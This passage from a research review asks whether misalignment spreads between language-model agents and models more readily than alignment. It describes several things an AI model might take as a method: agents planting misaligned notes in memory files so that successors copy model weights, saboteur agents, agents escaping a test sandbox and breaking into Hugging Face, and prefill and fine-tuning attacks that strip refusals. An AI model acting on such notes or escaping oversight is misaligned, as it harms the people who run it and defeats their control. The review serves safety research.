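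Chang and colleagues then tried to stop the drift. Repeating the system prompt before every turn made it worse, and Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 0.45. They think this happened because the prompt omits traits the model already has, such as agreeableness, but the repeated instruction to compete may also have contributed. When they added statements that the model had strongly agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, Llama's score rose by only 0.04 and DeepSeek's fell by 0.02 instead of rising. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama's ordinary player drifted towards the malicious player with the repeated prompt and towards the benevolent one with the added statements. Since a sentence or two of text could reverse the drift, it's hard to attribute it to a general advantage of misalignment.

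### A bias passed down a chain

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether an agent can pass on a bias without mentioning it, as in subliminal learning but through conversation instead of training. They arranged six copies of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain, with each agent writing to the next. A system prompt made the first agent favour a three-digit number that is linked, in this model, to a preference for a target animal. The team then asked each agent for its favourite animal, excluding the few conversations that had mentioned the target.

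After conversations about numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the model normally does, and the last agent 3.1 times as often. But conversations about random numbers also raised the rate. The first agent named lions about 20 times as often after the lion numbers as after random numbers, and the last agent about twice as often. At the end of the chain, the team could distinguish the effect of the chosen numbers from that of random ones for only three of ten animals. A two-way chain, in which replies travelled back to the first agent, gave similar results.

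The test of misalignment used a chain of three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The model answered 78.7% correctly with a neutral prompt and 63.4% with an openly misaligned one. The team picked the ten numbers associated with the most correct answers, which they called truthful, and the ten associated with the fewest, which they called deceitful.

| Agent | Correct after truthful numbers | Correct after deceitful numbers |
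|---|---|---|
| First | 71.8% | 70.8% |
| Second | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Third | 74.2% | 73.8% |

Both the truthful and the deceitful numbers left every agent less accurate than the neutral model. On the common scale, where the neutral prompt's score is 1 and the misaligned prompt's is 0, the third agent scored 0.71 after truthful numbers and 0.68 after deceitful ones. Most of the loss therefore came from having an odd conversation about numbers, and only a small part from which number was used. The experiment compares a good bias and a bad bias with each other, so it can't show which moved the agents further. The conference version of *Thought Virus* dropped the phrase "viral misalignment" from its title.

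### Beliefs that agents spread openly

Agents can also spread a belief by arguing for it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and a drive to spread it, using wording they had optimised to help it spread. The other five were working on a shared coding project. Two of the beliefs were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were misaligned (the supremacy of AI over humans and of one country over the rest). An agent counted as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

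The benign beliefs spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, while the misaligned ones generally spread only among the Gemini agents. Adoption of both kinds of belief was low when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach everyone else. The converted Gemini agents mostly wrote manifestos and made sure their files would last, and they rarely took more dangerous steps.

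In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and kept their files, but not their conversations, between meetings. Some beliefs survived ten meetings, but many faded. One message about AI supremacy blended with the agents' standard instructions to be helpful and became an offer to write monitoring scripts while waiting for humans to set a goal. A benign message about AI rights also lost much of its content, so the fading doesn't by itself favour good ideas.

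Corrections also spread through these conversations. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, and in many cases a warned agent persuaded the other to remove the idea from its files. When the team planted such an idea in Claude Sonnet 4.6's own instructions, the model even deleted it and warned the agent it was supposed to convert.

These are among the few results in which a good agent changed a bad one, and overall they give some evidence that alignment spreads more easily. But the comparison between benign and misaligned beliefs depends on how well the team optimised each message. The bad agents also got their values from a file they could rewrite, and a model with misalignment in its weights might be much harder to persuade.

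### How large a share of bad agents it takes

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a financial market in which agents exchange messages over a social network and trade for 30 days. In the main scenario, some agents try to drive up a price with misleading messages. The paper counts the society as collapsed if the harmful information spreads widely while prices become badly distorted or little trading takes place.

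Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful and became common over a narrow range. With 100 agents, it happened half the time when 4.7% of them were harmful, or about five agents. With 2,000 agents, the figure was 2.2%, or about 44. The team describes the pattern with two power laws for a society of N agents:

critical share ∝ N^(−ν)

critical number ∝ N^(1 − ν)

The estimate for ν is 0.222, so doubling the society lowers the critical share of harmful agents by about 14% but raises the critical number by about 71%. A fixed number of harmful agents therefore does less damage in a larger society. Letting information reach more agents made collapse easier, while making each agent more inclined to follow the others had little effect.

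A critical share of a few per cent fits the dose claim, that a small misaligned share has a large effect. But the figure is low partly because of the scoring effect: an episode counts as a collapse if the market crosses the threshold on any one of 30 days, even if the other 29 are calm. The result also concerns harm to the market rather than the spread of misalignment, since agents that trade on a false rumour may be victims of the harmful agents without having become harmful themselves.

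*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that selfishness took over in games about contributing to a common good. For every model, the group's welfare collapsed as the share of selfish agents grew. The researchers also let the mix of strategies evolve, with successful strategies becoming more common. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games, but in groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the games. The test allowed either selfishness or cooperation to spread. Selfishness won because it gave individual agents higher payoffs, and cooperation might win under other rules.

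Misaligned behavior can also arise without anyone planting it. Li and Acquisti (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending businesses for a simulated year. A classifier marked 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email as after an aligned one. For example, if 12% of replies to aligned emails were misaligned, about 18% of replies to misaligned emails would be.

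This odds ratio also means that the odds of a misaligned reply are about 40% lower after an aligned email than after a misaligned one. Without neutral emails as a baseline, it can't show whether misaligned emails raise the odds more than aligned emails lower them. The result is consistent with contagion, but low stock raised the odds of misconduct by nearly as much (1.58 times), and two businesses in a dispute may both write worse emails without either corrupting the other.

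### Whether good agents can correct a bad one

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents make soup in a video game while chatting. In most of the 720 episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It broke its promises, took over other agents' jobs, or put ingredients in inconvenient places. The researchers also varied how firmly they told the other three agents to watch for problems. In the strong version, they asked those agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and address that agent directly. The table gives the average number of soups in three minutes.

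| Fourth team member | Weak monitoring | Strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks its promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Under weak monitoring, the agent that misplaced ingredients reduced its team's output by two thirds, whereas an agent that did nothing would be expected to reduce it by about a quarter. The other agents noticed and named the culprit in 97% of these episodes, but in only 31% did any of them name it and describe the problem in the same message. Messages that did both were associated with recovery. The agent that broke its promises was noticed and named in 90% of episodes, and in 61% a single message named it and described the problem. These teams recovered better, often because another agent did the job instead.

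Strong monitoring helped against the worst saboteur, but with it a healthy team made three fewer soups out of eight, because its members kept interrupting one another over ordinary delays. If every bad agent were the kind that misplaces ingredients, strong monitoring would do more good than harm only when more than 59% of teams contained one.

The experiment shows that one bad agent can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't show whether alignment or misalignment spreads between agents. Heo and colleagues fixed the bad agent's behaviour, so it could answer politely but couldn't become aligned. They also didn't test whether the other agents became saboteurs.

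*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent trained to argue for cooperation can make its team cooperate more often. Teams of five agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which team members argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team. Teams of ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a copy fine-tuned on a larger model's cooperative and persuasive arguments raised cooperation to 62.2%, even though the payoffs in each round favoured defection.

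If a fully cooperative team would score 100%, the mixed team's position is 0.50, compared with a neutral share of 0.2 for one agent in five. This dose effect in favour of good behaviour is about as striking as many of those reported for bad behaviour. Most of the effect came from the agent's arguments. When it could only announce its vote, cooperation was 38%, a position of 0.18. One trained agent also raised cooperation among Llama-3.1-8B agents from about 65% to 92%, but Mistral agents responded less reliably.

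Hsing and colleagues trained this agent to persuade, and an agent with equal training in arguing for defection might do at least as well. The ordinary agents were uncooperative in a game, which is less serious than being malicious. When the team later replaced the trained agents with ordinary ones, the groups had not fully adopted cooperation as their own norm.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with agents that always set a cooperative example. Without them, a measure of cooperation fell by 0.031 per round over ten rounds. The decline almost stopped when they made up 10% of the group, and cooperation rose by about 0.012 per round when they made up 20%. The subtitle describes the result as an illusion of alignment, since agents can cooperate because others do, without any change in their values.

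### Group size and safety instructions

A group of agents can settle on one option even when its members have no preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose one of two words and rewarded them for matching. The "misalignment" in the title is a group's bias towards a word, not malice. Interaction could strengthen or reverse the model's original preference, or create one where none existed. The larger the group, the more often the same word won, and beyond a certain size it won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

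For very large groups, the researchers used an equation from the study of chemical reactions. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory of recent meetings is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Agreement on either word makes the right-hand side zero, so a group that fully agrees stays as it is. But if a few dissenters can tip the group away from one word and not the other, the group settles on the more stable word in the long run. Which word is more stable depends on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

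One option can thus beat another every time even when neither is morally better. Researchers could study good and bad conduct in the same way, by measuring how a model responds to each mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved models. If misalignment consistently prevailed with one model, that would reflect how that particular model responds, and another model might give the opposite result.

Adding safer agents does not always make a group safer. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of agents, scored on an index of collective pathology that covers behaviour such as suppressing dissent. In groups of ten, raising the share of agents with safety instructions lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations when the agents spoke English but raised it by 0.8 when they spoke Japanese. Of the 16 languages tested, eight showed the expected benefit and eight showed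 no effect or a harmful one.

Fukui compares this to treatment that harms the patient. One proposed mechanism is that agents with safety instructions appeal to group harmony when they should object to a particular act. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families tested, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. The study gave agents their safety instructions in a prompt, so models with better safety training might behave differently. The harm came from interactions among well-meaning agents, so it doesn't require a misaligned agent whose values prevail.

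### Notes for a successor

One agent can influence another without direct contact if the second reads what the first wrote. Many agents have a memory file that later sessions load automatically. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a misaligned agent can use such a file to get an aligned one to act for it, running 20 scenarios on 11 models. A system prompt made the first agent misaligned, but the agent lacked the tools or permission to carry out its goal. The second agent had what the first lacked, along with a normal prompt and an unrelated task. It inherited only the memory file.

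The second agent carried out the misaligned goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated that goal, in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent valued, and in none when the first agent had a normal prompt. The researchers searched for prompts that produced the behaviour and then measured the best ones, so these rates show what is possible, not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

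More harmful goals were harder to pass on. With stated goals, 48% of runs succeeded when the action was plainly harmful, such as copying a model's weights to an outside machine, and 68% succeeded when it was merely unwanted, such as rewording a user's email. With values alone, the rates were 14% and 22%. Screening each note with another model reduced success to 14% for harmful goals but only to 40% for unwanted ones, which can look like ordinary working advice.

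Das and colleagues also ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of their ten cases the memory file grew substantially, and in five of these eight the note remained almost fully effective. It stopped being effective in the three most harmful cases. In one of them, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it. The warning stayed in the memory file, and later agents no longer acted on the goal.

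A note can also let a weaker model influence a stronger one. In the scenario about copying weights, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own misaligned notes in one of eight runs and on GPT-5 Mini's in five of eight. Sol seldom wrote such notes but usually followed them.

An agent that obeys a note in its memory file has not necessarily adopted new values. It may take the note for a legitimate instruction from its operator, as it would most notes. The control runs compare a misaligned author with a normal one, so they confirm that the note caused the misconduct. They do not show whether misaligned goals spread more easily than aligned ones. Testing that would require a comparison with runs in which a misaligned successor inherits notes from a well-behaved author.

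### The Grok episode and the 2026 incidents

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. In its public apology, xAI said the cause was a change to the code around the bot, not the underlying language model. It said the change was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The change included faulty instructions that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

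The episode shows that text in the context can override a model's usual behaviour when the model's instructions encourage imitation. The bad text came largely from people, though, and an instruction to match a post's tone applies equally to kind posts. Grok may well have answered many kind posts in kind during the same 16 hours, but a few posts praising Hitler were enough to cause a scandal.

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Das and colleagues' summary of the published accounts, agents in separate test runs improvised a shared message board, where later agents read and built on earlier agents' notes. The UK AI Security Institute described another route after an incident in one of its tests. When an agent's context fills up, software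 replaces it with a summary so the agent can keep working. In this incident, the misconduct continued through several summaries, which may have passed on mistaken assumptions as facts.

These incidents show that shared notes and summaries can carry misconduct from one run to the next outside a designed experiment. They are weaker evidence that the notes caused misconduct in agents that would otherwise have behaved well. The agents in OpenAI's test faced similar tasks under similar pressure to succeed, and some might have cheated without reading any notes. Incidents are also a biased sample, because no one has a reason to write a report when a note leads a later agent to behave better.

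### Continuing another agent's misconduct

Researchers have begun to measure this kind of inheritance with continuation tests. They prepare a record of an agent's work, cut it off after the agent has visibly started to misbehave, and give it to the model being tested as though the earlier steps were its own. The model can continue the misconduct, correct or report it, or ignore it and go on with the task. In an early version, the model takes only one more step. In a longer version, the UK AI Security Institute gives the model a research project that already contains sabotage, then checks whether the model continues the sabotage and whether its reasoning matches its actions. In early results, frontier models sometimes continued the misconduct.

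These results are hard to interpret. Language models tend to stay consistent with whatever came before, so a model may continue the record as a kind of role-play. It may also notice that it didn't write the earlier steps, suspect a test, and behave unusually well. Consistency could help alignment too, since a misaligned model that inherits a long record of honest work might carry on honestly.

The reverse test would need a model that misbehaves reliably when it starts from an empty record. Researchers are building a wider set of continuation tests that covers memory files, shared code and messages between agents. One of their open questions is whether aligned models take up misaligned goals more easily than misaligned models return to aligned ones.

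## Is safety training fragile?

The main explanation for why misalignment might spread more easily than alignment is that safety training is fragile. But fragility alone favours neither, because a little training can also repair a misaligned model. Misalignment spreads more easily only if something also makes changes for the worse more common or more effective than changes for the better.

A model can lack refusals without being malicious. It will explain how to break into a house if a user asks, whereas a malicious model may suggest burglary to a user who only said they were bored. OpenAI removed refusals from the training data of one version of GPT-4o and rewarded it for answering every request, yet Wang and colleagues found that it gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. An explanation of how models lose refusals may therefore not explain how they become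 malicious.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a chat model with its pretrained version at each position in those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would.

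A simple product shows why training can stop there:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

If training brings the probability of a harmful opening close to zero, the probability of a full harmful answer is also close to zero, even if the model would still always continue from such an opening. Ordinary training data don't correct this tendency to continue, because people don't write example answers that start with bomb instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects it either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

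Qi and colleagues then fixed how the models' answers began. The pretrained Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model normally refused almost all the requests, but it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of them when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied forty. So a few opening words can shift a model toward safe-looking answers about as readily as toward harmful ones.

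The same weakness makes safety training vulnerable to fine-tuning. Training the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer. A modified loss that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens kept the final rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and to 3.2% with the modified one, which barely affected the quality of the summaries.

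Later theoretical work suggests that the way language models are trained makes their safety alignment shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a pretrained model's tendency to continue a text as it began leaves little training signal at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallowness to early tokens receiving stronger gradients, partly because they influence every later token.

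Different training data can still make safety deeper. Qi and colleagues added 256 training examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model's answers were started with five harmful tokens. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often less so, which suggests that shallowness isn't the only reason fine-tuning removes refusals. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the conversation before it replies. This spreads the changes from training across the assessment instead of concentrating them in the opening words.

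Some researchers doubt that a model's ability to recognize harm is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts, partway through an answer, the markers that normally begin an assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at those markers clearly distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, and the signal gets stronger as the answer gets longer. The model thus seems to retain information about harm that it doesn't use. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits the shallowness hypothesis in selected models but doesn't establish that post-training changes only style.

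If safety training is shallow, whichever parent model controls the opening words will largely decide whether the combined model refuses. That fits ALIGNBEAM, in which a small safe model restored many refusals by helping with only the first few tokens. Shallowness may also put refusals at a disadvantage in ordinary training, where nearly every example answer opens by helping the user. But it explains little about malice. When a user says they are bored, a misaligned model may suggest committing a crime. A safe model wouldn't refuse to answer that user either, so the problem can't be a missing refusal at the start.

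### Returning to the most-trained behaviour

A second hypothesis, elasticity, is that a model tends to return to the behaviour it was trained on most. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, base it on the link between prediction and compression. A token that a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a likely token (p = ½) takes one bit and an unlikely one (p = ⅛) takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that text. A model with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets achieves the best overall compression by prioritising the largest.

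Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a small amount of extra training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a small fine-tuning run would disturb the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

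The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, so it does not account for the order of training. But in the experiments on mixing good and bad data, the order mattered much more than the proportions. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues describe as its main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments do follow the order of real training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to safety. This result doesn't obviously follow from the spring formula,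 since more safety data should make the safety spring stiffer.

The initial drop was also faster in larger models, across three Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. It was faster after more pretraining too, across versions of the small model TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If the trend with size continues, safety training would be easier to undo in bigger models, but the largest model tested is small by current standards.

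They also tested whether it is easier to move a model backwards than forwards. They saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward). Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so backward training may have had lower loss only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

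Elasticity can predict that either alignment or misalignment will be easier to lose. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so refusals should be easy to lose. But safety training is usually far more extensive than the few thousand bad examples that make a model emergently misaligned, so that misalignment should also be easy to lose. The second prediction fits both the quick repair of misaligned models and the aligned teacher's advantage in two-way distillation.

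### A pull in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a more precise account of this pull. Let S be the model's current chance of giving an aligned answer. Let a be its next-token probabilities in answers that turn out aligned, b the same for misaligned answers, m its overall next-token probabilities, and t those in the training data. In the simplest version of their theory, which ignores how training on one token affects others, a small training step changes S in proportion to

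S(1 − S) × [(a − b) · t − (a − b) · m]

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first term in the square brackets is the data's "driving force". The second, with its minus sign, is the "rebound force", which opposes the model's current behaviour.

Suppose that aligned and misaligned answers use different words and are equally varied, with a · a = b · b = 0.5. The rebound is then −0.5S + 0.5(1 − S). It equals −0.4 for a model aligned 90% of the time (S = 0.9) and +0.4 for a model aligned 10% of the time (S = 0.1), so neither behaviour has an advantage.

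If the training text favours neither kind of answer, the driving force is zero and only the rebound remains. Training on unrelated harmless data should therefore make a safe model refuse less and a misaligned model less malicious, and experiments have found both effects. If the text matches what the model would have written, t equals m and the two forces cancel. That may be why König's control students, which trained on answers from a copy of themselves, kept most of their refusals.

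The formula also allows for an asymmetry, because the rebound is stronger for behaviour that varies less. Refusals vary very little. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If a · a is 0.8 for refusals and b · b is 0.2 for harmful answers, the two pulls balance when S is 0.2, so training on unrelated text would move the model towards refusing only a fifth of the time. This weakness comes from the uniformity of refusals, and narrow, repetitive malice would share it. In controlled safety experiments, Huang and colleagues found changes consistent with the predicted effect of narrowness.

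They also found that models relearn alignment faster than they first learned it, even after later training has hidden most of it. They call this the rehearsal priming effect, and they observed it with safety training, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. It offers another explanation for quick realignment: safety training leaves traces that later bad examples don't erase. If safety training were simply fragile, nothing would be left to speed up the repair. The mathematics is the same for alignment and misalignment, so a repaired model might also become misaligned faster the second time.

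### Good and bad examples in pretraining

If pretraining affects a model so strongly, developers could try to train for alignment at that stage. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text. About 1% of one model's data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, and another model got the same share of documents in which they behave badly. They tested the models on situations in which an AI had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

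| Pretraining data | Questions that the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

This comes close to a two-way test with a neutral starting point. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's score had room to move either way, and the amounts of aligned and misaligned documents were the same. The aligned documents moved the score by 36 points on the covered questions, while the misaligned ones moved it by 6. Part of the gap may be because web text already includes many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more has little effect. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment generally spreads more easily than alignment.

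The difference survived post-training and later harmless fine-tuning. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had seen aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. However, the aligned documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, so a strong tendency to choose well in described situations was not enough to stop the effect of bad examples from spreading. In tests before post-training, documents added near the end of pretraining had a larger effect than about ten times as many documents spread throughout, which elasticity based on volume alone would not predict.

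### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A third hypothesis is that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. This may explain why training a model on bad medical advice can lead it to produce text about wanting to rule the world, which neither shallowness nor elasticity explains. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn the bad behaviour and also learn to limit it to medicine. If the training data contain only medical questions, the loss doesn't reward the model for learning that limit.

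Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of broad solutions and narrow ones, which are confined to the training task. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low training loss with a small change to the model, and stable if the loss stays low when that change is disturbed. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found that different kinds of bad training converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. The broad solution had lower loss, was more stable, and influenced the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow solution did.

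Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. Any advantage shrank as they added more test answers, and they found no run that learned the financial advice equally well while staying clearly better aligned. This fits the hypothesis, but varying the schedule is a weak way to search, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution.

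In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, broad misalignment appeared only late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task with no detectable broad misalignment. This complicates the idea that broad misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow skill, because it would then be expected to appear no later. It may be easier only as a way to remove the last part of the loss, or it may begin earlier at a level too low for the test to detect.

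The hypothesis predicts the results of some combinations well. If all bad fine-tuning leads to a similar broad solution, averaging two models with different bad training should preserve their shared misbehaviour, as Zhou and Rodolà found with bad medical and financial advice. It also fits the conditional misalignment in Dubiński's mixtures, where the good examples favoured learning to misbehave only under certain conditions.

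The comparison is between broad and narrow misalignment, so it doesn't show that misalignment has an advantage over alignment. Broad alignment may be easier than narrow alignment by just as much. Del Pinal's models became safer in general after training on one type of harmful request, which suggests that this is sometimes the case.

### Characters learned in pretraining

The fourth hypothesis is that the broad solution is easy to learn because much of it already exists in the pretrained model. Pretraining text includes heroes, villains, experts and cynics, and a model learns to write as all of them. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

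Wang and colleagues tested this idea with the sparse autoencoder that revealed the toxic persona feature. From its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after bad training and steered GPT-4o with each one. Ten of them controlled misalignment especially strongly. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or satire. When the team rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned personas like these in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona.

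Rewarding a model for bad advice during reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment. A reward is only a single number per answer, whereas the thousands of written answers used in supervised fine-tuning could in principle teach a model a new character in detail. Wang and colleagues therefore take the result as a sign that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour.

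*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Adding one feature, which responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil", to an aligned Gemma 3 27B produced a rate of 62%. Subtracting a feature associated with megalomania from misaligned Gemma 2 models lowered the rate to close to 1%. These were the strongest effects. Only about a fifth of the features the team had selected as promising caused misalignment at all, and random features from the same pool almost never did.

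The bad training strengthened features for manipulation and mockery and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Restoring some of the weakened features also reduced misalignment. At the level of features, a model seems to lose its safety training and gain a bad character at the same time.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such a character is necessary. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, then recorded how its activations differed. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad data, the misalignment rate was 0.0% instead of 27.7%. Adding them to the original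 model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method doesn't separate that behaviour from broader misalignment. The model had already been post-trained, so the character may not come from pretraining alone.

It isn't clear what kind of text activates these characters most strongly. Vetter and colleagues found that the features responded to web pages about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment. Questions and answers that a language model generated from the same pages did. Zhang and colleagues caused broad misalignment with chemistry answers that people had written and other users had voted down. Human writing can therefore be enough if it takes the form of an answer, perhaps because the model then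 learns how it should respond and not just how villains talk. (Even the most popular chemistry answers caused some misalignment.)

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. Models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. The original GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, but also to 48% after training on secure code, so much of the change comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

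The persona hypothesis predicts that a combined model's behaviour will depend on which character the parent models and the data favour. The helpful assistant is one of these characters, and a misaligned model still has it, so a few good examples can bring it back. This explains quick realignment just as well as elasticity does. The hypothesis predicts a general advantage for misalignment only if villains are easier to activate than helpful assistants, and steering that works in both directions doesn't show that they are.

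### Models without safety training

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that bad fine-tuning erodes safety training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a harmful answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The pretrained and misaligned versions gave the answer similarly high probabilities, while the chat version gave it a much lower one. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment, though much less than malicious data does. This would be expected if models were partly forgetting their safety training. Whether misalignment is mainly the loss of safety training can be tested directly on models that never had any.

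Some of the pretrained model's tendencies seem to return when a model becomes misaligned, but the bad training data determine much of the rest of its behavior. Zhang and colleagues scored answers from misaligned models and their pretrained versions for harmlessness. If erosion were the whole explanation, the two versions should score similarly on each question. On general user questions and on questions designed to draw out harm, the average correlation was only about 0.3, so one version's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the other's. The overall scores also differed significantly in most comparisons.

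In the most informative test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both the ordinary GPT-4o and a version without safety training on the same bad advice, and the two became about equally misaligned. The second model had no safety training to lose, so the erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause of misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* adds weaker evidence from two pretrained models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, which each became misaligned after training on insecure code in one of two runs. In the run where both versions of DeepSeek changed significantly, the chat version lost 4.42 points of alignment on a ten-point scale and the pretrained version lost 2.29. Having more alignment to lose may therefore make the drop larger, but it doesn't seem necessary for a model to become misaligned.

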